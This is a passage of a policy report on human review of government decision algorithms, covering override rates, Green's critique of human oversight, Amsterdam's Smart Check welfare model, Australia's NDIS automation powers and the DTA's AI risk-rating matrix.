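The study has limits, and its workers seem to have had an easier task than many other reviewers. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Some differed from the recalculated scores because information about a family changed after the call, so a recalculated score may occasionally reflect facts that nobody knew at the time. Most importantly, the errors came from faulty data, and the workers could see better data, like a benefits caseworker who has the claimant's payslips while the model relies on a faulty wage file. If the model had instead given too much weight to correct information, the workers could not have found the mistake by checking the records.

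Correcting individual decisions did not repair the tool. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that workers might have found the database fault if the screen had shown the model's inputs. But they also warn that workers might then have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. They report that the fault was resolved and commend the county for disclosing it, which they say few organisations do.

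### Police officers and judges

Other field evidence is less favourable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research on live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. An officer comparing a face in a crowd with a similar one on a screen has little other evidence, unlike the hotline worker, who has a full family history.

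American judges often override tools that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again or miss a court date. Green cites studies from several places in which judges frequently rejected recommendations to release people, keeping more people in jail. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

A judge who detains someone against the tool's recommendation may have information the tool lacks, so an override is not necessarily a mistake. But a persistent racial gap among people with equal scores is a strong reason to examine the overrides. In Allegheny County, introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

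Judges may also notice errors in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and her co-authors describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and to discount those that were mistakenly severe. The study did not involve AI, but an agency could see the same pattern with a model's recommendations.

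### What an override rate can tell an agency

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers replace. Agencies can count it with little effort, but it is very easy to misread. If the Polish job-centre advisers rarely changed their rule-based tool's profiles, the profiles may have been right, the advisers may have trusted them too much, or managers may have discouraged changes.

The rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject:

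Override rate = (share wrong × share of errors caught) + (share right × share of correct outputs rejected)

The override rate depends on how often the system is wrong, how often staff catch its mistakes, and how often they override correct recommendations. An agency that knows only the override rate can't calculate any of these three. For example, three benefits offices could each decide 100,000 claims a year and override 2% of recommendations, yet catch different shares of the system's mistakes.

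| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Overrides that correct an error | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, excellent reviewers | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Poor model, trusting reviewers | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Good model, reviewers who override at random | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 3,920 |

Reviewers in the last office miss 1,960 errors and create another 1,960 by rejecting correct recommendations. The agency would have done better without these reviewers, yet they have the same override rate as those in the excellent office.

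Planting known errors in the queue would quickly distinguish the three offices. Reviewers in the excellent office would catch all of the errors, the trusting reviewers 20% and the random ones about 2%. Fifty planted claims would be enough to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 20%, but they would measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error planted. The agency should therefore vary the planted claims by type of error and group of claimant, so that it can detect selective adherence.

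The agency could also ask experienced caseworkers to decide a sample of claims again, blind, as the Home Office could do with IPIC. This would show that the model in the second office was wrong far more often than the override rate implied. The method works well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a payment counts as income. Where the law leaves discretion, two good caseworkers may reasonably disagree, so the agency needs to know how often caseworkers disagree with each other before it can interpret how often they disagree with the model.

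Outcomes are the most convincing evidence where they exist, but they are usually incomplete. Allegheny County had social workers' findings only for the families they visited. If the hotline wrongly dismissed a call, nobody visited the family, and the county often had no way to discover the mistake. Appeals against refused benefits have a similar gap, because people who receive too much money seldom appeal.

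The main strength of the Allegheny study is that it compares how often workers overrode the tool when it was right and when it was wrong. The tool labelled some referrals as needing approval to drop. Workers declined to investigate 34% of all the referrals with this label, and 43% of those labelled by mistake. The 34% alone would have shown only that workers were willing to disagree with the tool, but the higher rate for mistaken labels shows that they disagreed more often when it was wrong.

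A high override rate isn't reassuring by itself either, as shown by the professionals who rejected 45% of the advice. Green notes that some official guidance on meaningful review treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is effectively automated. If an agency responded by pressing staff to disagree more often, the excellent office could end up performing like the random one. Green thinks an agency whose model needs a great many overrides should improve the model or stop using it.

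### When the model is better than the reviewer

A more accurate model makes it harder for reviewers to reduce errors overall. While the benefits model is wrong in 2% of claims, caseworkers remove more errors than they add only if they reject less than about 1.2% of its correct recommendations. If the model improves until it is wrong in 0.5% of claims, that limit falls to 0.3%, and caseworkers who review as well as before may add more errors than they remove.

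*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experimental studies. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination reduced performance when the AI was better alone and improved it when the person was better. It also tended to reduce performance in making decisions and improve it in creating things.

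That review sets a demanding standard, because the human and the model together must do better than either does alone. Suppose caseworkers alone decide 90% of claims correctly, the model alone 98% and the two together 96%. The combination fails by the review's standard, but claimants get far fewer wrong decisions than they did from caseworkers alone (4% instead of 10%). An agency that cannot legally leave the decision to the model should care most about whether the model improves its caseworkers' decisions. An agency that could automate the task also needs to know whether caseworkers improve on the model's decisions.

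Explanations do not reliably help people catch the system's mistakes. Green cites experiments in which explanations failed to help people make better use of predictions, and others in which they made people trust wrong predictions more. In one experiment, explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more even when they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Other researchers found that making a model transparent reduced people's ability to notice and correct its errors. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw an explanation with every grade, but the explanations did not lead them to follow the fair model more than the biased one.

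The evidence on training is somewhat better. Training can reduce automation bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to check the system. Asking reviewers to make a preliminary decision before they see the output can also improve results. Green considers this one of the more promising ideas, along with tools that present useful information without recommending anything.

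A model can also change what reviewers think about without their noticing. In simulated court cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave a defendant's risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. Similarly, a benefits model that predicts only the chance of overpayment might lead caseworkers to think less about hardship. Counting overrides would not reveal this effect, because it could occur even if caseworkers rejected every recommendation they considered wrong.

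### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that governments have built policy on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but never tested it. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the system produces a particular output. His criticism therefore applies to case-by-case review at the system level, but not to sampling outputs in bulk or deciding which tasks to automate.

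He examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance and ten documents about American risk tools, including Allegheny County's. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for meaningful human input. None required an agency to test, before deployment, how people would work with the algorithm.

Green concludes from the research on reviewers that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also cause harm. Politicians and the public feel safe with an algorithm because a person will check it, so they accept systems they would otherwise reject. Blame for errors also shifts towards the person who checks, although someone else chose the system.

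Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court insisted that judges keep their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because the tool can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The contradiction is less complete than he suggests, since a score could change the sentence in a close case without affecting a clear one. But he is right that the court had little evidence that judges could limit a score's influence in this way.

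Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing the reviewers and letting algorithms decide alone. In the terms used here, this is mostly oversight at the environment level. For high-stakes uses, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing before adopting it. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

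If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, with people supervising it. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency would also have to show that its reviewers can do their job. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who will use the tool. After deployment, the agency would keep monitoring how officials respond to the tool, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

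Finally, the agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the use before it began. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they adopt surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and explains how its final rule responds to them.

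### Replies to Green

The Allegheny study is the clearest evidence against Green's pessimism. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that the county's workers compensated for many wrong scores, and they argue that agencies should preserve people's freedom to contradict a system. The county had defended its tool by saying that workers' willingness to use their own judgement would prevent most unintended harm. Green, writing after the study, treats that defence as an example of unfounded reassurance, acknowledges the study's finding in half a sentence, and sets it against evidence that algorithmic errors make experts' judgements worse.

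Evidence from Allegheny County alone cannot outweigh all the other research, but it shows that the quality of review depends on the conditions reviewers work in. Green could accept that and keep his proposal. He would ask the next agency to show that its staff have similar records, time and experience, instead of assuming that they will perform like Allegheny's.

Green's critics make a stronger point about how to obtain that proof. De-Arteaga and her co-authors warn that even well-designed trials can be poor guides to social policy, and that workers may treat an invented call differently from a real allegation of child abuse. An agency could reject a useful tool because volunteers in a laboratory used it badly, or approve a dangerous one because officials were more careful than usual during the trial. A test before launch would also have missed a database fault that nobody had foreseen. Green's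 requirement for monitoring after deployment partly addresses these problems.

In the benefits agency, full review can cut wrong decisions from 2,000 to 800, an improvement worth keeping even though errors remain. Green responds that reviewers may be worth having and still be a bad reason to adopt the system. If officials would consider the model too inaccurate to use without caseworkers, they should have evidence that the caseworkers make its decisions accurate enough.

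Part of Green's argument does not depend on the evidence about reviewers. Even if a person checked facial recognition matches perfectly, that would not answer people who object to the surveillance itself. Green thinks better review could even make such a system harder to oppose, because its defenders could point to the safeguard. This will not persuade someone who considers the surveillance legitimate, but experiments on reviewers cannot settle that disagreement.

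Gathering the proof would also take a lot of work. Suppose the benefits agency gives each of its 20 caseworkers 50 old claims for which experts have already settled the right answers, along with the model's recommendations. Ten of each caseworker's recommendations are wrong. If caseworkers catch 60% of the 200 errors, the agency can be fairly confident that their true catch rate is between 53% and 67%.

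The agency would learn much less from the 800 correct recommendations. If caseworkers rejected 1% of them, the true rate could easily be below or above 1.2%, the point at which caseworkers start to do more harm than good. To measure the rate to within 0.2 percentage points, the agency would need about 9,500 correct recommendations, which would take nearly 3,200 hours to read. Caseworkers would also probably be more alert in the test, where one claim in five contains an error, than in ordinary work, where only one recommendation in 50 is wrong, so the agency would still have to plant errors in the real queue after launch.

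## Who decides which tasks an agency may automate?

An agency can avoid having to test reviewers by never giving a model an unsuitable task. Usually programme staff propose a task and senior officials decide whether to automate it, within limits set by the legislature. Sometimes an elected politician decides, as in Amsterdam, where an alderman ended a welfare fraud model that its team wanted to keep testing.

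The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) criticises American state leaders who accept claims about AI's benefits and plan how to introduce it before asking whether to use it. Officials can avoid this by answering a few questions in order, since any of the answers may end the project before the agency has paid for a model.

### From a problem to a decision

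Officials should state the problem without naming a tool. If managers at the hypothetical benefits agency ask for "AI to speed up claims", they have already chosen the remedy. If they instead write that claimants wait six weeks, mainly because one claim in three arrives without a payslip, a better application form becomes a serious option. Services Australia follows this order, at least in its written strategy, which is to identify a need first and then consider whether automation or AI suits it.

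The officials also have to find the law that gives somebody the power to decide these claims, and check whether that person may leave all or part of the decision to a computer. If the law forbids this, the agency can't do it, however accurate the model is.

They can then split the task into steps. The hypothetical agency's model recommends granting or refusing a claim in a single step, but a caseworker deciding the same claim does several different things.

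| Step | Does it need discretion? | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the income from a payslip | No | Software, with caseworkers checking a sample |
| Decide whether a payment counts as income | Sometimes | A written rule for common payments, a caseworker for the rest |
| Compare the income with the legal limit | No | A written rule |
| Weigh hardship | Yes | A caseworker |

Reading the payslip is the only task that clearly calls for machine learning. Services Australia already divides some of its rule-based processing in a similar way. In what it calls partial claim automation, an officer completes the tasks that need manual assessment, and the computer then finishes the claim. Because the officer goes first, she has no recommendation from the computer to defer to.

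A step that looks mechanical can still require judgement. Comparing income with a limit is arithmetic for someone on a steady wage, but for a fruit picker the result may depend on which weeks the agency counts.

The officials should next compare the model with options that don't use AI, counting the staff time that oversight would take. Suppose a better form would save four minutes a claim, or about 6,700 hours a year. The model would save six minutes a claim, or 10,000 hours a year, but caseworkers would spend 3,200 hours testing it before launch and 1,700 hours a year reading a 5% sample. The model would save about 5,100 hours in its first year, less than the form, and 8,300 hours in later years. The agency might reasonably introduce the form now and see how much of the problem remains.

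Time saved is a poor basis for choosing which tasks to automate unless the agency also knows who bears the errors and whether anyone can undo them. If the agency wrongly grants a claim, it loses money and can try to recover it, though that may push the claimant into debt. If it wrongly refuses one, the claimant may fall behind on rent and lose her flat, and a back payment six months later will not get it back. Since July 2025, Amsterdam has used a tool to select requests from people on low incomes who qualify for relief from city taxes. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*, an official always makes the final decision. Wrongly selecting a request mostly costs the city money, but eligible people could be refused relief if officials start to assume that everyone the tool does not select is ineligible.

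Officials also need to check the data before they approve anything. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives the example of a person whose assets were once too high for her to receive a benefit but no longer are. If the municipality has not updated the record, an algorithm will wrongly find her ineligible. Officials at the invented agency could compare 100 entries in the employers' wage file with payslips. If 2% of the file's entries were wrong, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error.

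The agency can then refuse the use case, run a trial or approve it. Services Australia has committed to documenting such decisions, including who made them and which options they considered. Agencies should record refusals too, because another team may later propose the same idea without knowing why it was refused.

An approval or a trial should also come with written conditions for stopping. The invented agency might agree to end a trial if the model wrongly recommended refusal for self-employed claimants more than 1.5 times as often as for others. Officials should choose that figure before they see the results, because once they have spent two years on a model, they will find it much easier to argue that a disappointing number is good enough.

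### What business experts contribute

Much of this depends on business experts, who know how the law works in real claims and which exceptions manuals rarely mention. Technical staff at the invented agency might treat an unanswered letter as a sign of fraud because past fraudsters often failed to reply, but an experienced caseworker knows that people in hospital also fail to reply.

The same experts can misjudge their own proposals. The Federation of American Scientists notes that state officials may feel pressure to seek AI's potential benefits. A programme manager who has already lost the budget for six caseworkers because the model is expected to replace them will find it hard to reject the model. She may also accept that it is "95% accurate" without asking whether the technical staff tested it on new claims or on the ones used to train it. Experts can also mistake their office's habits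 for the law, so a model that copies those habits will look right to them.

For these reasons an agency needs to include other people in the decision. Lawyers can say whether the office's usual practice is lawful, and technical staff can explain what the tests actually measured. Claimants know things that neither group does, such as what they lose by taking a morning off work to bring in documents.

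Claimants who are consulted may not agree to automation. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly, and they still fundamentally rejected the use of AI. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in developing such systems, but an agency that consults them must be prepared for them to oppose the system entirely.

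In its strategy, Services Australia promises scrutiny by staff, legal advisers, advocacy groups and subject experts, and says that multidisciplinary teams from inside and outside the agency will assess each solution. But these arrangements have gaps. According to the agency's transparency statement, the accountable official who oversees high-risk AI uses is also the general manager for automation. That person will understand the systems well, but may find it awkward to reject work from their own division. At the time of the strategy, the agency was only considering a review of its older automated processes, some of which may never have passed the checks it now applies to new ones. The agency also counts routinely generating "valuable and viable use cases" as a sign of success, but has no measure for the unsuitable ideas it rejects.

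An agency could reduce the problem of pressure by letting business experts block a use case but not approve one alone. This would give them power where their knowledge is strongest, in spotting what a model would get wrong.

### Two legal approaches to discretion

Legislatures can limit which tasks agencies may automate. Finland's 2023 legislation confines automated decisions to matters that need no case-by-case consideration, and requires an authority to make a documented decision before it deploys the automation. Under a similar law, a benefits agency could let a computer compare a claimant's wage with a limit, but a caseworker would have to decide the claim if the claimant cited hardship. An auditor or a court could examine the agency's written decision to deploy the system.

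Under this approach, somebody must still decide which matters need individual consideration. An agency short of staff could define that category too narrowly, or replace a judgement about hardship with a fixed threshold so that the decision no longer seems to need a person. A strict limit on automation may also keep people waiting for an official when the right answer is obvious.

Australia has gone much further in the law on its National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the NDIS bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defined these to cover exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. In a submission to Parliament, the Human Technology Institute (2026),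 a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, said the provisions would let the chief executive of the agency running the scheme automate a broad range of administrative action.

Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026), and it became law with Royal Assent the next day. The government made many amendments to the bill, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), which summarises those moved in the Senate on 18 August, lists none on automation. The Greens and independent members still considered the automated-decision powers too broad, abilityNEWS (2026) reported that week.

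An agency may have the legal power to automate decisions about people's support without yet using it. People with Disability Australia's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), current to 1 October, explains that most of the Act's changes will not happen straight away and that much of the detail is still being developed.

The department's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) presents the power as coming with "protections and requirements" on how the agency automates decisions. The Human Technology Institute, though critical of the bill, accepts that thoughtful automation could benefit the scheme. A practical argument for a wide definition is that laws often make even a routine payment depend on whether an official "is satisfied" that something is true. If computers could never do anything that involves forming a state of mind, an agency might be unable to automate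 even the simplest payment.

That argument supports automating routine findings of fact. It gives much weaker support for automating decisions about how much help a disabled person needs, which critics fear most. UTS (2026) argues that such decisions are more dangerous to automate because they have no single right answer and somebody must weigh the person's circumstances. The bill required the government to issue guidance on automation but did not specify its content, so in UTS's view too much would depend on the minister or chief executive of the day. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner who co-directs the Human Technology Institute, added that an automated NDIS decision would be harder to review.

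In *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), People with Disability Australia asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making altogether. A ban would protect people from computer errors, but it could also delay simple requests that nobody would refuse. Parliament could have kept most of the speed, and left the harmful decisions to people, by allowing computers to approve clear cases and sending every possible refusal or reduction to an official.

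Pressure to save money makes the breadth of the power more worrying. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the bill largely kept the cuts proposed in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years. That figure is for the reforms as a whole, and nobody has attributed it to automation. But officials under pressure to save that much may automate tasks they would otherwise have left to people.

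The Australian government has asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies. iTnews links this work to the Robodebt scandal, in which an automated scheme raised welfare debts. A royal commission into the scandal recommended better governance of automation.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that an agency can choose a task carefully and still end up with a system it cannot defend. The city began designing this machine-learning model in 2019 to identify welfare applications that should be investigated. A caseworker normally does this first screening. Investigators can then demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find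 no wrongdoing.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. It later estimated that it had spent about €535,000 on the project, which the projected savings would have covered in under three months.

Smart Check scored each application using 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers chose a type of model that lets people inspect how it reaches a score, and left out gender, nationality and, eventually, age. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The training data was a weak point from the start because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, and the city admitted that labelling applications as worth investigating involved subjective judgement.

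Officials consulted the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved. They presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, only in late 2021, about two years after design began.

In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform that documents city projects, the council's members objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory and that the city was using people's data without democratic control. They also wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and thought it disproportionate to process everyone's data to find a small number of irregularities. The designers removed age and some other variables but carried on. They treated the advice as a list of faults in the model, although the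 council had objected to the whole use case.

The city then ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists that obtained the model and had the city run further tests, published these figures for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
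|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A non-Dutch applicant was about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged (17.7% against 13.7%). But among the applicants the model flagged, Dutch applicants were more often flagged by mistake. Whether the model was biased against one group or the other depends on which measure people consider fair.

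The share of applicants wrongly flagged equals the share flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. For non-Dutch applicants, this is 53.0% × 33.3% = 17.7%. The city could equalise both the share of applicants wrongly flagged and the share of flags that are wrong only by flagging Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. It chose to equalise the share of applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

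That choice is defensible, but it is a political decision about who should bear the model's mistakes. Members of the elected city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

To reduce the bias, the designers weighted past cases in the training data by nationality. The new version wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, but it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and treated full-time parents worse relative to other people. Internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

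In mid-2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one official would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff also had training and instructions to help them avoid automation bias.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model increased the number of investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

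Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account of the city's evaluation. It reports that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer applications, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. The journalists also relied on totals supplied by the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

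The pilot was also small for this purpose, so the reversal may be partly chance. If half the 1,600 applicants were women, a 22% difference would clearly stand out from chance only if the model had wrongly flagged about 320 people, a fifth of all applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations had a simpler cause. The model's threshold was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained the bias.

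The project manager acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate, and wanted about 12 more months to work on it. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended stopping because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. Alderman Rutger Groot Wassink ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The register entry lists Smart Check as out of use, but still includes the claim that the model can choose applications better than a member of staff.

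Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds the decision difficult because the city returned to caseworkers whose screening was also biased. The city's earlier tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. The city promised a report on these biases but has postponed it several times. His criticism is a fair reason to improve the caseworkers' screening, but the city had other ways to do that besides an unproven model. One council member asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. De Zwart wondered why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied.

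### Permission that expires

Smart Check was a pilot, so the city had to decide again before continuing it. Many systems have no date by which such a decision is due. In *AI and the Public Sector*, written for the Open Rights Group in the UK, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) proposes authorising each AI system only for specified uses. An agency would need a new assessment and authorisation to use the system for anything else. He would also require an impact assessment before deployment, and set expiry dates, known as sunset clauses, for approved systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

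Authorising each use of a model separately would guard against gradual changes of purpose. Suppose the invented agency approves a model that predicts which claims will arrive without a payslip, so that staff can send reminders. A year later, somebody notices that the same scores could easily be used to choose people for fraud investigations. The model would be unchanged, but its errors would lead to home visits instead of unnecessary letters.

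An expiry date requires a system's supporters to show that it should keep running, instead of leaving critics to persuade the agency to stop using it. The Australian Taxation Office could not have shown this for the 14 models that auditors examined.

The main objection is that these procedures slow down useful services. In a letter to the city's audit office during the Smart Check pilot year, Amsterdam's executive argued that giving up algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). It mentioned cars that scan number plates to check parking payments and systems that help the city step in early when residents risk serious debt. Delay can hurt the people whom authorisation is meant to protect. If De Zwart's algorithm found 500 eligible people a month, a six-month approval process would leave 3,000 people waiting longer for money they were entitled to.

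Mackenzie-Gray Scott replies that it is misleading to treat regulation and innovation as simple opposites, and he cites surveys in which most people in the UK want stronger rules for AI. The surveys are evidence of public support, but not of how long an authorisation would take or how many bad systems it would prevent.

The workload could also make expiry dates ineffective. If Services Australia had to renew permission for each of its 600 automated processes every three years, officials would decide about 200 renewals a year, or four a week. They might soon approve them as carelessly as a tired caseworker accepts recommendations. An agency that has let its staff shrink also cannot easily let a permission lapse. Without its model, the invented agency can decide only about half of its claims, so officials would feel obliged to renew its permission. An expiry date is therefore credible only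 if the agency has a plan and enough caseworkers to carry on without the system. Limiting expiry dates to high-risk systems, as Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes, would keep the number of renewals manageable, but it would also give agencies a strong reason to rate their systems as low risk.

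## How is the risk of a use case rated, and what follows from the rating?

Expiry dates, senior approval and yearly reviews take a lot of staff time, so agencies tend to reserve them for high-risk systems. This makes the risk rating one of the most important decisions at the environment level. Australian federal officials find the rating on a matrix of likelihood and consequence, while Canadian officials add up points. In both countries, the agency that wants the system rates its risk.

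### Australia's matrix

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) piloted a draft of its AI impact assessment tool with volunteer agencies from September to November 2024. In December 2025 it updated the government's AI policy and made assessments compulsory for the uses of AI that the policy covers. Agencies must start by 15 December 2026, and *AI use case impact assessment*, the part of the policy that sets out these duties, gives them until 30 April 2027 to deal with systems they already use.

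According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), the policy covers any use of AI that could do more than insignificant harm, materially influence administrative decisions, affect the public without human review, or handle personal or classified information. It excludes incidental uses such as grammar checkers. The model used by the invented benefits agency is covered because it handles personal information and influences decisions about people's income.

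An assessing officer, who may be a business expert, fills in the form, and an approving officer reviews it. Each use case has an accountable owner, who may also be the assessing or approving officer.

The assessing officer rates eight risks: reduced access to services, unfair discrimination, stereotyping, harm to people or the environment, loss of privacy, two kinds of security problem, and damage to public confidence. For each risk, the officer chooses a consequence, from insignificant to severe, and a likelihood, then looks up the rating for that combination. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the rating for the whole use case. If officials are unsure or disagree, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* tells them to choose the higher rating.

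The matrix used in the 2024 pilot appears in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment*. It has five levels of likelihood: rare, unlikely, possible, likely and almost certain. For each consequence, these likelihoods lead to a low, medium or high rating:

| Consequence | Low rating | Medium rating | High rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | Possible or below | Likely or above | None |
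| Minor | Unlikely or below | Possible or above | None |
| Moderate | Rare only | From unlikely to likely | Almost certain only |
| Major | None | Unlikely or below | Possible or above |
| Severe | None | Rare only | Unlikely or above |

Only six of the 25 combinations give a low rating. The pilot listed a ninth risk, that AI would influence decisions affecting people. The DTA has since removed it, but such influence is still enough to bring a use case within the policy.

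More importantly, officials now start by rating inherent risk, which is the risk before the agency adds any new controls. At the end, they rate residual risk, which is the risk that remains after controls such as human review. In the pilot, they took account of planned controls, so they were rating residual risk.

### What each rating triggers

If all eight risks are low, the assessing officer can recommend ending the assessment there. Once the approving officer agrees, the agency may go ahead, though it still has to monitor the system.

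If any risk is medium or high, the agency must complete a full assessment, change the use case until every risk is low, or abandon it. Changing the use case can make it safer. For example, the benefits agency could stop using its model for recommendations and use it only to read payslips, so that caseworkers make the decisions that could cause harm. But an officer could also reword the form without changing the system, so the approving officer should ask what has changed in practice as well as on the form.

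In a full assessment, officials explain how they will test and monitor the system, treat people fairly, protect privacy and allow people to challenge decisions. They then list each medium or high risk with its controls and give the use case an overall residual risk rating.

If a use case has a high inherent risk rating, the policy also requires a board or senior executive to govern it, and the agency must report it to its accountable official and, once it decides to deploy, to the Digital Transformation Agency. It requires a review of the system at least every 12 months. For a medium rating, agencies only have to consider whether a board or senior executive should govern the use case, and the policy sets no maximum interval between reviews.

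During the pilot, a medium risk rating required a legal review and then a decision from an internal governance body, according to *Internal review and next steps* by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The DTA now only suggests that agencies consider legal advice at that level. Officials who ignore planned controls when they rate risk will probably give more medium ratings than before, and those ratings will have milder consequences.

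The pilot gave a practical reason to relax the rule. Officials took 14 use cases beyond the threshold assessment, and none of them completed legal review. Lawyers usually wanted several weeks, and some asked what they were supposed to approve. Unfinished reviews protect no one, but a benefits agency that goes without legal advice on a medium-risk model may learn only in court that the law required a person to weigh hardship.

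An agency that gives a use case a high rating must tell the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), but it still decides for itself whether to use the system. The DTA considered whether high-risk systems needed central oversight and found no strong evidence for it in the pilot, where participants reported only two high ratings among 43 use cases. The pilot is weak evidence either way. Most of the volunteers chose simple, low-risk projects, and the DTA's *Context, data and rationale* acknowledges that some officials may have rated risky projects as low because they did not know enough about AI.

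### Wrongful refusals and the value of a caseworker

Suppose the assessing officer at the benefits agency considers the risk that a fault in the model will lead to at least 100 wrongful refusals in a year. She must choose a consequence from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence guidance table*. The description of a moderate loss of access includes "considerable access challenges for a modest number of users", with delays and frustration. A major loss is extensive and may affect essential services. She chooses moderate because 100 people are a small share of 100,000.

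Business experts tell her that such a fault has about a 30% chance of occurring in any year. In this example, the agency defines "possible" as a 20% to 50% chance, "unlikely" as 5% to 20% and "rare" as anything lower, so the fault is "possible". Combined with a moderate consequence, that gives a medium rating.

Under the pilot's rules, she would then have considered the caseworkers who check every refusal. If they noticed 60% of such faults in time, the chance of harm would fall from 30% to 12%. Harm at that level counts as unlikely, but an unlikely harm with moderate consequences is still rated a medium risk. The rating would become low only if the harm were rare, which would require the caseworkers to notice more than 83% of the faults in time.

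An officer who assumes that reviewers would notice 90% of errors arrives at a 3% chance and a low rating. The assessment then ends before anybody has asked how the agency will test or monitor the system. The rating therefore depends on the officer's estimate of how well the reviewers perform, and if she is too confident in them, she never has to answer the questions that might have corrected her. Research on reviewers shows that they can perform much worse than an agency expects.

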